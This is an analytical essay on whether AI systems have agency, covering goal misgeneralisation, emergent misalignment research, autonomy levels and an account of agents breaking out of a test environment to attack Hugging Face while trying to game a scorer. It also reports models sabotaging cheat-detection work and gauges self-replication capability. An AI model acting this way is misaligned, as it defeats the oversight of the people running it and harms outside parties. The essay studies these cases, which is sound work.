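Mele's story shows that being designed is not enough to rule out having goals of one's own. Diana planned Ernie in far more detail than any AI developer could plan a system, and Ernie still has goals. But the story gives no evidence that any AI system resembles Ernie, because Mele stipulates that Ernie is a normal human being.

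### Determinism and randomness

A related objection is that a computer program cannot really choose, because it is deterministic and developers added any randomness it has. Rehak uses this added randomness to explain why a chatbot can answer the same question differently each time.

He is right about the mechanism. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next piece of text, and ordinary software then picks one, usually using a random number. Developers can also make the software always pick the most probable piece, which makes the answers vary much less.

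But we can't tell from either setting whether the program has agency. Suppose the company had the ticket program take its random numbers from radioactive decay, measured by a Geiger counter. Nobody would then have determined the numbers, even indirectly, but the program would be no better at choosing a refund. Turing noted that people sometimes describe a computer with a random element as having free will, though he would not use the phrase himself. He added that an observer usually can't tell whether a machine has a random element, because one that follows the digits of pi can behave in much the same way.

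Determinism also doesn't clearly separate machines from people. Nobody knows whether the laws of nature determine every human choice. If they do, a deterministic program is no different from us in this respect. If they don't, and a chance event in a cook's brain tips her towards soup instead of salad, she did not cause that event.

A defender can say that people have a power to choose that is neither determined nor random. Johnson's account of John, who freely forms an intending to act when he shoots Mary, seems to need something like this power. It would separate people from programs, but the defender has to show that people have it. Requiring it for agency would also probably exclude the cat that stalks a bird, although we ordinarily say that the cat is acting.

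### Goals that nobody wrote down

So far, we have assumed that people set an AI system's goals. If the system learns, they can do this by writing instructions or by training it. The company wrote the instruction to clear the backlog, but what the program does with it depends on dispositions in the model that nobody wrote. The developer chose examples and a way of scoring the model's output, and a training procedure then adjusted the weights to improve the score. Different dispositions can earn the same score, so the procedure may produce one that the developer did not have in mind.

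*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) reports an early demonstration. The researchers trained a program to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past monsters and other obstacles to reach a coin. They rewarded the program for reaching the coin, which was always at the far right of the level during training. When they then put the coin in random places, the program still got past the obstacles skilfully, but it often ran past the coin and carried on to the end of the level.

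In training, going to the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same reward, so the reward could not favour the behaviour the researchers wanted. They called the result "goal misgeneralisation", in which a system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal. The error became less common when they varied the coin's position in even a small share of the training levels.

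"Goal" may be too strong a word. A program that has only learned to press the right-hand button has a habit, like the clockwork mouse. We would need a test like the one with the cheese and the ice to tell whether the program has a goal or a habit, but nobody intended it to learn either.

Results from language models are more complicated. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) further trained GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote code with security holes and did not tell the user. When they then asked it selected questions unrelated to programming, it gave harmful or hostile answers about a fifth of the time, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model did not do this.

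The researchers also trained a model on the same kind of insecure code, but in these examples the user said he needed it for a computer security class. That model did not become hostile. So the change depended on what the examples suggested about the assistant's character, as well as on the code. The researchers chose every example, but they had not set out to produce a model that praised the enslavement of humans. But a model can give hostile answers without working towards a goal. A collection of such answers might well lack the unity of purpose that Shea (2025) requires in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*.

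In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on real tasks where those cheats worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways they had not trained or instructed it to. In one test, they asked it to help write code for research into detecting such cheating, and it tried to sabotage the work in 12 per cent of cases.

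The researchers had made cheating easy to learn, so the experiment does not show how often ordinary training has this effect. But sabotaging a detector makes sense as a way to protect the cheating, so it is better evidence of a goal than a hostile remark is. When the researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable, it still cheated, but most of the other misbehaviour disappeared.

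People caused whatever goals the models in these experiments had, since they wrote the examples and ran the training. If "people set its goals" means only this, the same is true of parents and their children. If it means that people *chose* those goals, these experiments are counterexamples, at least to the extent that the models had goals at all.

### The capacity, the task and the steps

The phrase "people gave it its goals" can mean that people supplied any of three things: the capacity to have goals, the task, or the intermediate aims along the way, such as finding a customer's order before deciding on a refund. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton count the ability to identify and start on such sub-goals as part of solving problems at all.

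A restaurant cook is an agent even though she supplies only the intermediate aims in her work, such as starting the stock before she cleans the mussels. Her capacity for goals comes from evolution, her parents and her teachers, and the owner sets her task by putting fish soup on the menu.

Any capacity the ticket program has for goals likewise comes from its developer, and its task comes from the company, but the program sets many of the intermediate aims itself. Functional agency concerns how a system chooses its means, so a task set by someone else does not rule it out.

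The program and the cook still differ in an important way. The cook makes the soup partly for reasons of her own, such as paying her rent or learning the trade. If the owner takes soup off the menu, the cook stops making it but still has those reasons, and she may look for another job if the new menu bores her. If the company cancels its instruction, we would expect the ticket program to stop and do nothing further.

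One way to tell whether a goal is the program's own is to ask whether the program would keep pursuing it after the people who set the task changed their minds, or against their instructions. If it would not, there is good reason to call its goals borrowed. But we would learn this by testing the program, and another system built by the same people in the same way might behave differently.

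## How much do deployed AI systems do without people?

A program that would stop as soon as the company cancelled its instruction can still have a lot of operational autonomy, meaning that it can do a great deal on its own before anyone cancels the instruction. The comparison with kitchen tools is appealing partly because it assumes that AI systems have very little operational autonomy, like a knife that a cook holds the whole time she is cutting.

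A program's operational autonomy depends on how it is deployed as well as on the program itself. At the ticket desk, the company decides whether the program can issue refunds without asking, which tools it can use, how long it runs, and whether anyone checks its replies before they go out. If the company changes any of these, the same model will do more or less without people. *Socio-technical aspects of Agentic AI* (Donta, Saleh and colleagues, 2026) describes the behaviour of such systems as "co-determined" by their technical design and their socio-technical context.

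People also have less operational autonomy when someone keeps intervening. A kitchen hand whom the chef keeps correcting would have more if the chef left the room, but is an agent either way. So the same pattern in AI systems doesn't show that they lack agency, though defenders of the argument may take it as support.

### Five levels of autonomy

Engineers have long graded machines by how much they leave to people. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the risks of AI agents, traces such scales to a ten-level one that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remotely controlling undersea equipment. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes five levels for AI agents, each named after the role it leaves to the user, meaning whoever makes the initial request.

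| Level | The user's role | What the user still does |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Plans and directs the work. The agent helps on request and carries out nothing without approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work with the agent, and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Gives advice and states preferences, while the agent leads |
| 4 | Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or needs permission for something consequential |
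| 5 | Observer | Reads the log, and can otherwise only switch the agent off |

Suppose that during the day a clerk opens each ticket, asks the ticket program for a draft reply, corrects the draft and sends it. The program is then at level 1. At night, the administrator tells the program to clear the backlog and goes to bed. It works at level 4, holding any refund above 200 dollars until she can approve it. If the company removed the limit and left her no way to intervene except an off-switch, the program would be at level 5. The company could make all these changes in an afternoon without altering the model.

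Feng and colleagues' main point is that autonomy is a design decision, which developers can make separately from decisions about what the agent is able to do. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it needs a person's approval before every step, while an agent whose only tool is a calculator has a lot if it does sums in the background all day with nobody watching.

Feng and colleagues suggest that an outside body could certify the highest level of autonomy at which an agent works. The certificate would cover a particular model with particular tools in a particular environment, and a new tool could invalidate it. Testers would first run the agent on a set of tasks without help. If it reached a pass mark, it would count as level 5. If not, they would repeat the tasks with a person who approves or rejects actions, then with one who also gives advice, and so on until the agent passed.

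A drawback of the test is that it measures how much help an agent needs to succeed. An incompetent agent that never asks for help would get a low level, even though a careless company could leave it running all night.

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such scales, repeats a 2025 judgement that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation. Whether this is true depends on what "fully" means. The top level of Feng and colleagues' scale requires only that the user take no part while the agent works. The ticket program would reach that level without its refund limit, but it would still depend on the people who chose its task, connected its tools and wrote the refund policy.

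### Time horizons

Whether a company can sensibly leave an AI system to work alone depends partly on how long a task the system can finish. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, measures this with a "50% time horizon", the length of task, in human time, at which a model succeeds half the time. To calculate it, METR's researchers estimate how long skilled people take to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then run the model on the same tasks.

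Suppose a model completes 70% of the tasks that take people four hours and 30% of those that take sixteen. METR fits a curve to success rates against the logarithm of task length. The model's 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, would be eight hours, which is midway between four and sixteen on a logarithmic scale. It would succeed at least 80% of the time only on tasks of about two and a half hours or less.

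Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports METR's finding that the company's model Claude Mythos Preview could work for "at least" 16 hours. METR said this was at the upper end of what it could measure without new tasks, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) calls any measurement above 16 hours unreliable with the current tasks. To find the task length at which a model fails half the time, researchers need enough long tasks that it fails, and METR has too few tasks longer than about 16 hours.

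A 50% time horizon of 16 hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person 16 hours, though the model may finish them much sooner. A company therefore cannot safely hand it just any two-day job. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and a definite way of scoring the result, unlike a job such as settling a dispute with a supplier. But the figure does show that a model can complete a long series of steps without a person choosing any of them. A knife or a backup script has no time horizon in this sense, because somebody has already chosen every step it carries out.

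AI systems also succeed less often on longer tasks outside the laboratory. In the January 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a continuing study of how people use its models, Anthropic found that Claude did worse on tasks that would take a person longer.

### People in the loop

In the September 2025 edition of the same study, Anthropic reported that 77 per cent of business uses of Claude through its programming interface followed patterns of automation, in which people hand over a task instead of working through it with the model. On Claude.ai, the web browser version, the share was about half. These figures do not cover how long Claude worked or whether anyone checked the result.

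More recently, Anthropic said that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, as The Next Web reports in *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The figure is self-reported, and it does not show who decided what the code should do.

People at Anthropic still review the code, so the defenders are right that people remain involved, but their role is changing. Claude now produces code faster than people can review it, according to The Next Web, so review has become the bottleneck. An engineer who approves forty changes in an afternoon decides whether each one goes ahead, but she did not design any of them. Feng and colleagues also worry that approvers will stop paying attention and agree to everything, which would leave almost every decision to the agent even though a person still gives approval.

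### Omohundro's chess robot

In all these cases, people set a task and the agent worked on it. Cases where an agent does something outside its task are harder to interpret. Johnson and Verdicchio discussed an imaginary case of this kind in *AI Anxiety* when they objected to a prediction by Omohundro.

Omohundro described a robot whose only goal is to play chess well. It has a reason to resist being unplugged, because it couldn't play chess afterwards, and its goal gives it no reason to avoid murder. It also has a reason to rob banks, because money would buy chess books, and to break into computers, because more computing power would improve its game. Omohundro argued that the robot could have these intermediate aims without anybody giving them to it.

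Johnson and Verdicchio replied by asking "who put the knife in the hand of the robot?" To stab someone, a robot needs a hand, software to control the hand and sensors to locate the victim. People must have built these, or at least have given the robot the means to acquire them. Johnson and Verdicchio thought Omohundro had taken a metaphor too far. They argued that "goal" and "drive" do not mean the same thing for a robot as for a human being.

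Their question works well for the knife but less well for breaking into computers, because a program can do that without a new body. It needs a network connection and the ability to write and run code, and companies give AI agents both for ordinary reasons.

Johnson and Verdicchio allowed that people might adopt "inadequately bounded AI" that escapes human control, and thought this was already a real possibility with certain systems. On their view, if a program broke into computers in pursuit of a harmless goal, as in Omohundro's example, we would find people who had left it able to do so. In July 2026 something close to that example happened, and investigators found such people.

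### The Hugging Face incident

OpenAI was testing several of its models on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of test software through one particular weakness and retrieve a code as proof. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents got around the controls that were supposed to isolate them and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face did not yet know whose agent it was.

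OpenAI then let two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, examine its records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, which were meant to work separately. About 1,200 of them found a message board that one agent had improvised on an internal service, and used it to exchange more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

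Many of these agents had impossible tasks. ExploitGym's makers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of its tasks cannot be solved through the intended weakness. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board were among those 198.

The agents soon found other ways to produce correct flags. But some had read the research paper on ExploitGym and concluded from it that an automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained the flags. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how this scorer worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so a correct flag would have been enough, and the attack could not have improved their scores.

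The evidence about motives comes mostly from the reasoning the models wrote out as they worked. Wijk and colleagues used an AI system to classify this reasoning for 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer and 89 as looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. The researchers had no time to check these labels in detail. OpenAI gives more weight to the search for ready-made solutions than Wijk and colleagues do.

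The investigation had other limits. It took six days on OpenAI's premises, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, although the researchers say they noted every removal that was important to their conclusions. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and some of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. They could not rule out that it had misled them.

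OpenAI had instructed the agents to use only the intended weakness. Many agents noted in their reasoning that Hugging Face was outside the task. One of them continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". A few refused to join. In another case, an agent asked the others whether it should email the owner of some private data, and dropped the idea after another agent objected that this would be manipulation. But these concerns seldom limited what the agents did, and Wijk and colleagues found no attempt to alert a human.

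Feng and colleagues had suggested that developing level 5 agents may be justifiable for closed environments, where their actions cannot affect the outside world. OpenAI's test environment was supposed to be closed. A certificate of autonomy means little unless somebody knows which tools an agent has and where it can act, and these agents changed both while running.

### The British tests

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) saw something similar on a smaller scale from 25 to 28 July, when it gave agents a cybersecurity task and ran the test 122 times. In 10 of these runs, agents did things on the live internet that AISI had not authorised and that targeted real people and organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

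According to AISI's technical paper, quoted in Willison (2026), the attempts failed and, as far as AISI knows, nobody was harmed. Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* adds that these agents did not break out of anything. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters. Yet AISI also described one sequence of actions by Mythos 5 as its clearest example so far of an AI engaging in sustained and possibly deceptive behaviour towards a real person without specific instructions to do so.

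Both incidents happened in tests with reduced safeguards, so they do not show how often an agent at an ordinary ticket desk would do something similar. They are still relevant to whether AI systems act only as people direct them, and people commonly interpret them in two ways.

### An engineering problem

James Lewis makes the general case for the first reading, that people did it, in an article for CEPA, a foreign-policy research centre. He argues that AI does not "go rogue", any more than a Tesla does when it misses a stop sign. In his view, machines follow instructions and have no intentions, so what looks like a rogue machine is either a coding error or a missing rule. He also suspects that talk of rogue AI lets people shift the blame from the programmer to the program.

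Much about the Hugging Face incident supports this reading. People at OpenAI assigned the hacking tasks, many of which were impossible, and launched agents that could keep working on them for days. They did not apply the safeguards that protect OpenAI's public products. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several warnings. A team at OpenAI had noticed agents using a message board and reaching the internet as early as May, but the people who handled a related security problem in July did not know how significant this was. OpenAI also had a system for monitoring its models' reasoning but was not running it on these tests. The company believes the current version would have raised the alarm more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

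This reading explains why the incident was possible and how people could have prevented it. In a test OpenAI designed afterwards, the model's tendency to break into surrounding systems could fall by a factor of more than 100 when it ran with the software and instructions of the public ChatGPT product. A description of the model alone would therefore be badly incomplete, as Johnson and Verdicchio's account of sociotechnical blindness predicts.

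But gaps in security do not explain everything, because a model must also act on them. OpenAI seems to accept this. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*, it concluded that the incident was as much a failure of alignment (roughly, of getting a model to aim at what its developers intend) as of security. AISI's results suggest the same. It tested seven models, and one of them took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions. Less capable models might have been unable to take such actions, but that would still be a difference between the models.

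Lewis's claim that AI systems only carry out human instructions also fits the Hugging Face case badly. No rule was missing, because OpenAI had told the agents to use only the intended weakness. Lewis could reply that the objective that counted was the score, not the written instruction. But although people had produced the tendency to cheat through training, nobody at OpenAI had decided that agents should get a pass by any means. OpenAI's investigators found that elaborate cheating had become more common during a training run that contributed to the model, and that the training had reinforced it.

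Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior". The name suggests stories in which a genie grants a wish in a way the wisher never wanted. In this comparison, a person supplies the goal and the machine finds its own way to achieve it. But a genie usually follows the exact words of the wish, while OpenAI's agents violated the exact words of their instructions.

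Lewis also has a narrow idea of intent. He says a machine would have it only if it decided independently to act in its own interests, which he thinks has never happened. But a clerk who breaks into a rival firm's office to help her employer intends to break in, even if she isn't serving her own interests.

### Targets that nobody chose

On the second reading, the key fact is that no person chose Hugging Face as a target. OpenAI itself writes of dangerous actions "that no human directed". One agent thought that some data on the site might be useful and asked the others for login details. Another found login details that people had left exposed online, and hundreds of agents joined in once the approach seemed to be working. To explain why the agents attacked this company and not another, we have to look at what they were trying to find out, because nothing in OpenAI's plans for the test explains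 it.

The agents also changed what they did in response to results, as functional agency requires. One agent that had been coordinating much of the work hoped that Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. When others found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack.

The agents were also wrong about how OpenAI scored the test. Their attack makes little sense under the real scoring rule, but it makes sense if we suppose they assumed a different one, so Dennett's intentional stance is useful here. A thermostat with a faulty sensor also responds to something false, but the agents got their error from reading a research paper. None of this shows that the agents had intentions in the stricter sense, and their exclamations of excitement on finding the message board are not good evidence that they felt excited.

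One real case differs from the leaking pipe, which does not look for a new outlet after a repair. In early July, after agents had overloaded the internal service, OpenAI blocked a known way of gaining extra access and rebuilt the service, which erased an earlier message board. It restarted the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found new ways to communicate and to reach the internet. These agents were newly started and the old messages were gone, so no single agent was persisting with a plan. The behaviour looks more like a stable tendency of the model.

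The incident supports part of Omohundro's prediction, because the agents acquired intermediate aims that nobody had given them, including getting access, login details and computing resources that might be useful later. Johnson and Verdicchio's question has a complicated answer here. People had left the means within the agents' reach more than they had deliberately provided them, since OpenAI had supplied the internal service so that agents could install software, and strangers had left the login details exposed for no purpose.

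However, a program told to hack is much more likely to break into computers than one told to play chess, so this is a weaker test of the prediction than it might seem.

The agents also showed little of the self-protection that Omohundro expected. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their chance of passing, or end their run, so that others could learn from the result. Omohundro could answer that many of them expected to fail anyway and had little to lose, but at least one gave up a large remaining budget after others urged it to.

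This second reading tends to leave out how the agents came to behave this way. OpenAI trains some models to work in teams and thinks the unauthorised communication grew out of that training. The phrase "the AI decided" is also misleading here because it suggests a single decision-maker. Many agents had no clear idea how the attack would help them and joined because others were already at work. One held back over doubts about harming a real company's systems, then continued when another agent posted "GO", which it treated as authorisation.

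Someone who believes that only whole systems act could say that the group attacked Hugging Face and no single agent did. That may be the best description of some of what happened, but it does not show that the agency belonged to people, because the group that picked the target and divided up the work consisted entirely of programs. People had built everything it ran on, but most of them did not know the group existed.

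The agents also did not decide when the attack would end. Early on 12 July, a large share of them, including the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think some outside process shut them down before they had finished. Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day, a week before OpenAI realised the agents were its own.

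## What follows from an AI system's need for people to power and repair it?

Every AI system now in use would stop if people didn't run the power stations, make the chips and replace failed disks. Nobody disputes this. People have concluded from it both that AI systems have no agency and that they will stay under human control, but neither conclusion entails the other. A prisoner is under the control of guards but still has agency, and a forest fire can burn out of control without having any.

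### Agents that would stop without others

The conclusion about agency rested on the unstated premise that nothing has agency if it would stop without others. Taken literally, this premise is false. A patient on a ventilator may die within minutes if the power fails and nobody comes, but she is still acting when she writes on a pad that she wants to see her daughter before she sees the surgeon. An astronaut depends on thousands of people on the ground for her air and water, and still decides which experiment to start with.

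A tapeworm has no mouth or gut, absorbs food that its host has digested, and cannot live for long outside a body. If we hesitate to call it an agent, its dependence on its host is not the reason, because we would hesitate just as much over an equally simple worm that lived on its own in a pond.

A defender can reply that all three examples are alive. The ventilator moves air, but the patient's body still makes blood cells and heals wounds, whereas a server doesn't make or repair its own parts or the program that runs on it. This is a better argument than the one about stopping, and some philosophers and biologists have developed it in detail.

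### Self-maintenance

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, looked for what earlier definitions of an agent had in common. They settled on a system that does something by itself, according to certain goals or norms, in a particular environment. From this they derived three conditions:

1. Individuality: the system marks itself off from its surroundings. A desk, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them, but a cell makes its own membrane.
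2. Interactional asymmetry: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
3. Normativity: the system regulates what it does by norms of its own, so it can fail by its own standard. A planet can't fail to follow the laws of nature.

A kitten that its mother is keeping warm meets the conditions of individuality and normativity, since it is a living individual and needs the warmth, but it fails the third condition because the mother does the warming. The tremors of someone with Parkinson's disease come from that person's body but serve no norm. A bacterium that swims towards sugar meets all three conditions.

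The asymmetry condition was the hardest to define. Barandiaran and colleagues first considered saying that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, but a gliding bird uses the wind's. Nor can one simply measure which side has more influence over the other. Someone who dives off a cliff and someone who falls off it move in almost the same way, and gravity dominates both descents. Their solution was to look at who changes the terms of the interaction:

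dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the system, E is the state of its environment, and Q stands for the conditions that govern how each affects the other. The first two equations are symmetrical. In the third, the system itself changes some of those conditions during some period T. The diver's muscles take her from standing on rock to falling freely. The person who slips makes the same transition, but not through anything she did to regulate the interaction.

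Under the full definition, which combines the three conditions, an agent is a network of processes. Each process depends on at least one other, makes at least one other possible, and would tend to run down if isolated. The network also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in ways that help keep some of those processes going.

This definition allows for dependence, because the network needs conditions that only its environment can provide. So the account does not support the usual argument that dependence rules out agency. Needing electricity would no more disqualify an AI system than needing sugar disqualifies a bacterium. But the fact that an AI system does not produce or repair itself could disqualify it.

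The definition also applies to one kind of interaction at a time. Barandiaran and colleagues say that a patient in surgery is not the agent of what the doctor does to her, even though it serves her body's needs. By the same reasoning, the patient on the ventilator is the agent of her writing but not of her breathing.

### Language models and the three conditions

Barandiaran later applied this test to language models with another philosopher, Lola Almendros. In *Transforming Agency* (2024), they conclude that the models are not autonomous agents. The models fail the individuality condition because people and outside equipment produce and maintain them. It is even unclear whether the individual would be the text going through the model, the model's operations or the hardware underneath. The models fail the normativity condition because the measure of error used in training comes from outside,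 and nothing is at risk for a model if it does badly.

Barandiaran and Almendros partly concede the point about asymmetry. A model by itself responds to a prompt and stops. But it also works from its own earlier output, and the memory, planning and tools in an AI agent give it more influence over what comes next. They compare such a system to the hero of the film *Memento*, who can't form new memories and leaves himself notes and photographs to carry on with his plans.

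Their case is strongest on individuality, because the ticket program did not make its weights or its server and does nothing to repair them. One piece of their evidence on normativity is weaker. They say that ChatGPT does not realise it has made a mistake unless someone prompts it, but the ticket program can receive an error message from the refund tool and try something else without being prompted. They could answer that the program still loses nothing if the customer never gets her refund.

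Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, makes the stronger claim that an algorithm always acts on behalf of somebody else or does not act at all. Jaeger approaches AI through the theory of living organisation and contrasts algorithms with organisms. A cell makes its own proteins and the fats in its membrane. These fold and assemble properly only because the cell keeps its internal chemistry within limits by controlling what passes through the membrane, so each part of the cycle relies on the others. An organism's basic goal, which nobody gave it, is to keep this cycle going.

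Jaeger accepts that a program can simulate self-production, but doubts that the simulation would be alive. Computer engineers keep software as separate from hardware as they can, while in an organism the two are inseparable. A simulated cell could repair its simulated membrane without doing anything to maintain the computer it runs on.

Barandiaran and colleagues, by contrast, hold that life is sufficient for agency but not necessary, and that the processes in the network might be social habits or patterns of brain activity instead of chemical reactions. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), builds on this to ask whether groups, and systems that combine people with machines, can be autonomous agents. She argues that the biological approach can support the claim that they are, while an approach based on intentions cannot. A company that repairs its own servers and trains its own staff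 might then be an autonomous agent even if the program on those servers is not. This would fit the view that only the whole system acts, but not the view that only people have agency.

The case of a program that supports itself financially is less clear. Suppose an AI agent translates documents for money and uses the money to rent its server. If the rent goes up and the agent takes on more documents to cover it, it has adjusted its dealings with its surroundings in a way that keeps it running. This begins to look like agency on a generous reading of the 2009 definition, but not on a strict one, because the agent buys the upkeep of its parts and produces none of them. People buy food too, but their bodies turn it into muscle and bone.

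### Which sense of agency is at issue?

People who worry about AI usually want to know what it may do, such as whether a program will empty the refund account or break into another company's computers. For this purpose, functional agency is more relevant than self-maintenance, and a system can have either one without the other.

| | What others supply | Does it make and repair its own parts? | Does it change its actions when their effects change? |
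|---|---|---|---|
| **Patient on a ventilator** | Breathing, food and care | Yes | Yes |
| **Astronaut** | Air, water, food and a spacecraft | Yes | Yes |
| **Tapeworm** | Digested food and a place to live | Yes | Only in simple ways |
| **Virus** | The cell that makes every part of it | No | No |
| **AI agent at the ticket desk** | Power, hardware, training and a task | No | Yes, if it is competent |

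A virus does not maintain itself, and it depends on its host more completely than a tapeworm does, but doctors still take viral infections seriously. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not maintain themselves either, and some volunteered to end their own runs. The attack was real even though, on the biological account, these facts count against the agents' agency.

Jaeger argues that AI systems are not agents and concludes that we should discuss the dangers of current, narrow AI and not the "extremely unlikely prospect" of true agency in machines. He draws this conclusion too quickly, because it follows only if dangers beyond those of current AI require a system that manufactures itself. Barandiaran and Almendros are more careful. They warn that people who play down language models may overlook what the models can do, and they leave open the empirical question of whether AI agents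 can operate "as if" they were genuine agents.

The biological account is more relevant to a different question, whether switching off the ticket program would be bad *for the program*. There it makes sense to ask whether the program has anything at stake, and the account explains how a bacterium could have something at stake without having a mind.

### A stock exchange without people

The conclusion that AI systems will stay under control does not depend on whether they are agents. Someone defending it could accept that the ticket program is an agent and still say that people can stop it because they control its power supply.

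In *AI Anxiety*, Johnson and Verdicchio compare stories about an AI that runs without human beings to a global stock exchange taken over by trading bots. The bots keep trading even though nobody wants to make money any more and no real companies are behind the shares. The scene is absurd for two reasons. A share is a claim on a company, so the trades would no longer mean anything. The exchange would also soon break down, because nobody would maintain its buildings, networks or power supply.

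This is a good reply to anyone who thinks today's AI systems could outlive us. But an exchange can also get out of control while people still work there. Suppose the bots begin to trade in a way that harms pension savers. The companies still exist, the trades still mean something, and the technicians still come to work because their employers profit from the trading. The technicians' maintenance keeps the exchange running, and the savers can't stop it.

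Milton Mueller, who studies internet governance, argues in an article for the Internet Governance Project that only living things have purposes of their own. He says that to act against its programming, a machine would have to move from "passive dependence" on the energy, materials and code that people supply to maintaining and reproducing itself. Mueller thinks greater intelligence does not bring a machine any closer to this. He points out that cockroaches and rats are very good at surviving without being superintelligent, and that computers can be switched off.

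Mueller appeals to the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied in the 1940s how a machine might reproduce. In outline, such a machine needs a description of itself, a device that can build whatever a description specifies, and a device that copies the description for the offspring. In one version, von Neumann imagined the machine surrounded by ready-made parts that it only had to pick up and assemble. Mueller argues that getting the parts is the hardest problem, and that we are no closer than in 1950 to programs that can build the materials they need to exist.

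He is right that a language model can't make a chip, which takes mines, chemical plants and some of the most complicated factories in the world. But a program can copy itself without making a computer. It needs only access to one that somebody else has built and keeps running, much as a virus needs a cell.

AISI has also tested models on capabilities they would need to copy themselves across the internet, such as obtaining money and computing power. In two years, the success rate of the best models rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent. AISI cautions that these were controlled tests and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions. A high score on separate tasks also overstates the chance of completing all of them. If copying took four steps and a model had an independent 60 per cent chance of completing each, it would complete all four in one attempt about 13 per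 cent of the time. A model that can try again may do better, unless a failed attempt leads to its detection.

### Noticing, agreeing and affording to stop

A program that copied itself would still depend on people, but no longer on any particular person. Dependence gives people control only if those the system depends on notice what it is doing, agree to stop supporting it and can manage without it.

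People who power an AI system may not notice what it is doing, and their ability to switch it off gives them no control over actions they don't know about. OpenAI could have switched off the agents that attacked Hugging Face at any time, but it did not know about the attack.

Even when everyone knows about a program, they may not all refuse to run it. Suppose ten companies could host it, any one of them would be enough, and each refuses with a probability of 0.9, independently of the others. The probability that all ten refuse is

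0.9 × 0.9 × ... × 0.9 = 0.9^10 ≈ 0.35.

So the program finds a host about 65 per cent of the time, even though each of the ten companies has a 90 per cent chance of refusing. For there to be a 95 per cent chance that all ten refuse, each would need about a 99.5 per cent chance of refusing. With fifty companies that each have a 90 per cent chance of refusing, the chance that all of them refuse falls to about half a per cent.

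In practice, the companies' decisions would not be independent. If all ten obeyed one regulator, and it ordered a refusal with probability 0.9, the chance that all refuse would be 0.9 instead of 0.35. It also matters whether the companies can replace one another. If the program needed all ten, a single refusal would stop it. Very few firms can supply the most advanced machines for making chips, so people may have more control over the production of new hardware than over where an existing program runs.

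People can also come to depend on AI systems, which makes switching them off more costly. Johnson and Verdicchio themselves write that it may be possible to turn off machines that have got out of control, but that the consequences will be greater "the more dependent we have become on AI". Suppose the company with the ticket desk sees a 5 per cent chance that the program has started to issue improper refunds, which would cost 40,000 dollars before anyone could check. The expected loss is 2,000 dollars. While the company still has clerks who can take over, a day without the program costs it 500 dollars, so it switches the program off. A year later it has dismissed the clerks, and a day without the program costs 10,000 dollars. If only money counts, the company now leaves the program running, even though the suspected risk is the same and the off-switch still works.

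### Will institutions go on needing people?

What happened to the company could also happen to a whole society. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well mainly because they have always needed people. We steer them deliberately when we vote or choose what to buy, but they also have to meet our needs to some extent because they run on our work. In the United States, wages and other payments for labour have stayed at around 60 per cent of national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent. So businesses mostly need people both to make things and to buy them.

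States need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs guards, who may refuse an order. Kulveit and colleagues support this point with "rentier states", which rely more on income such as oil revenue than on taxes, and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. A state that relied on taxes from AI companies, and whose police and army were largely machines, would need its citizens even less. Culture has also depended on people. An ideology that ruined its believers tended to disappear with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one without human believers.

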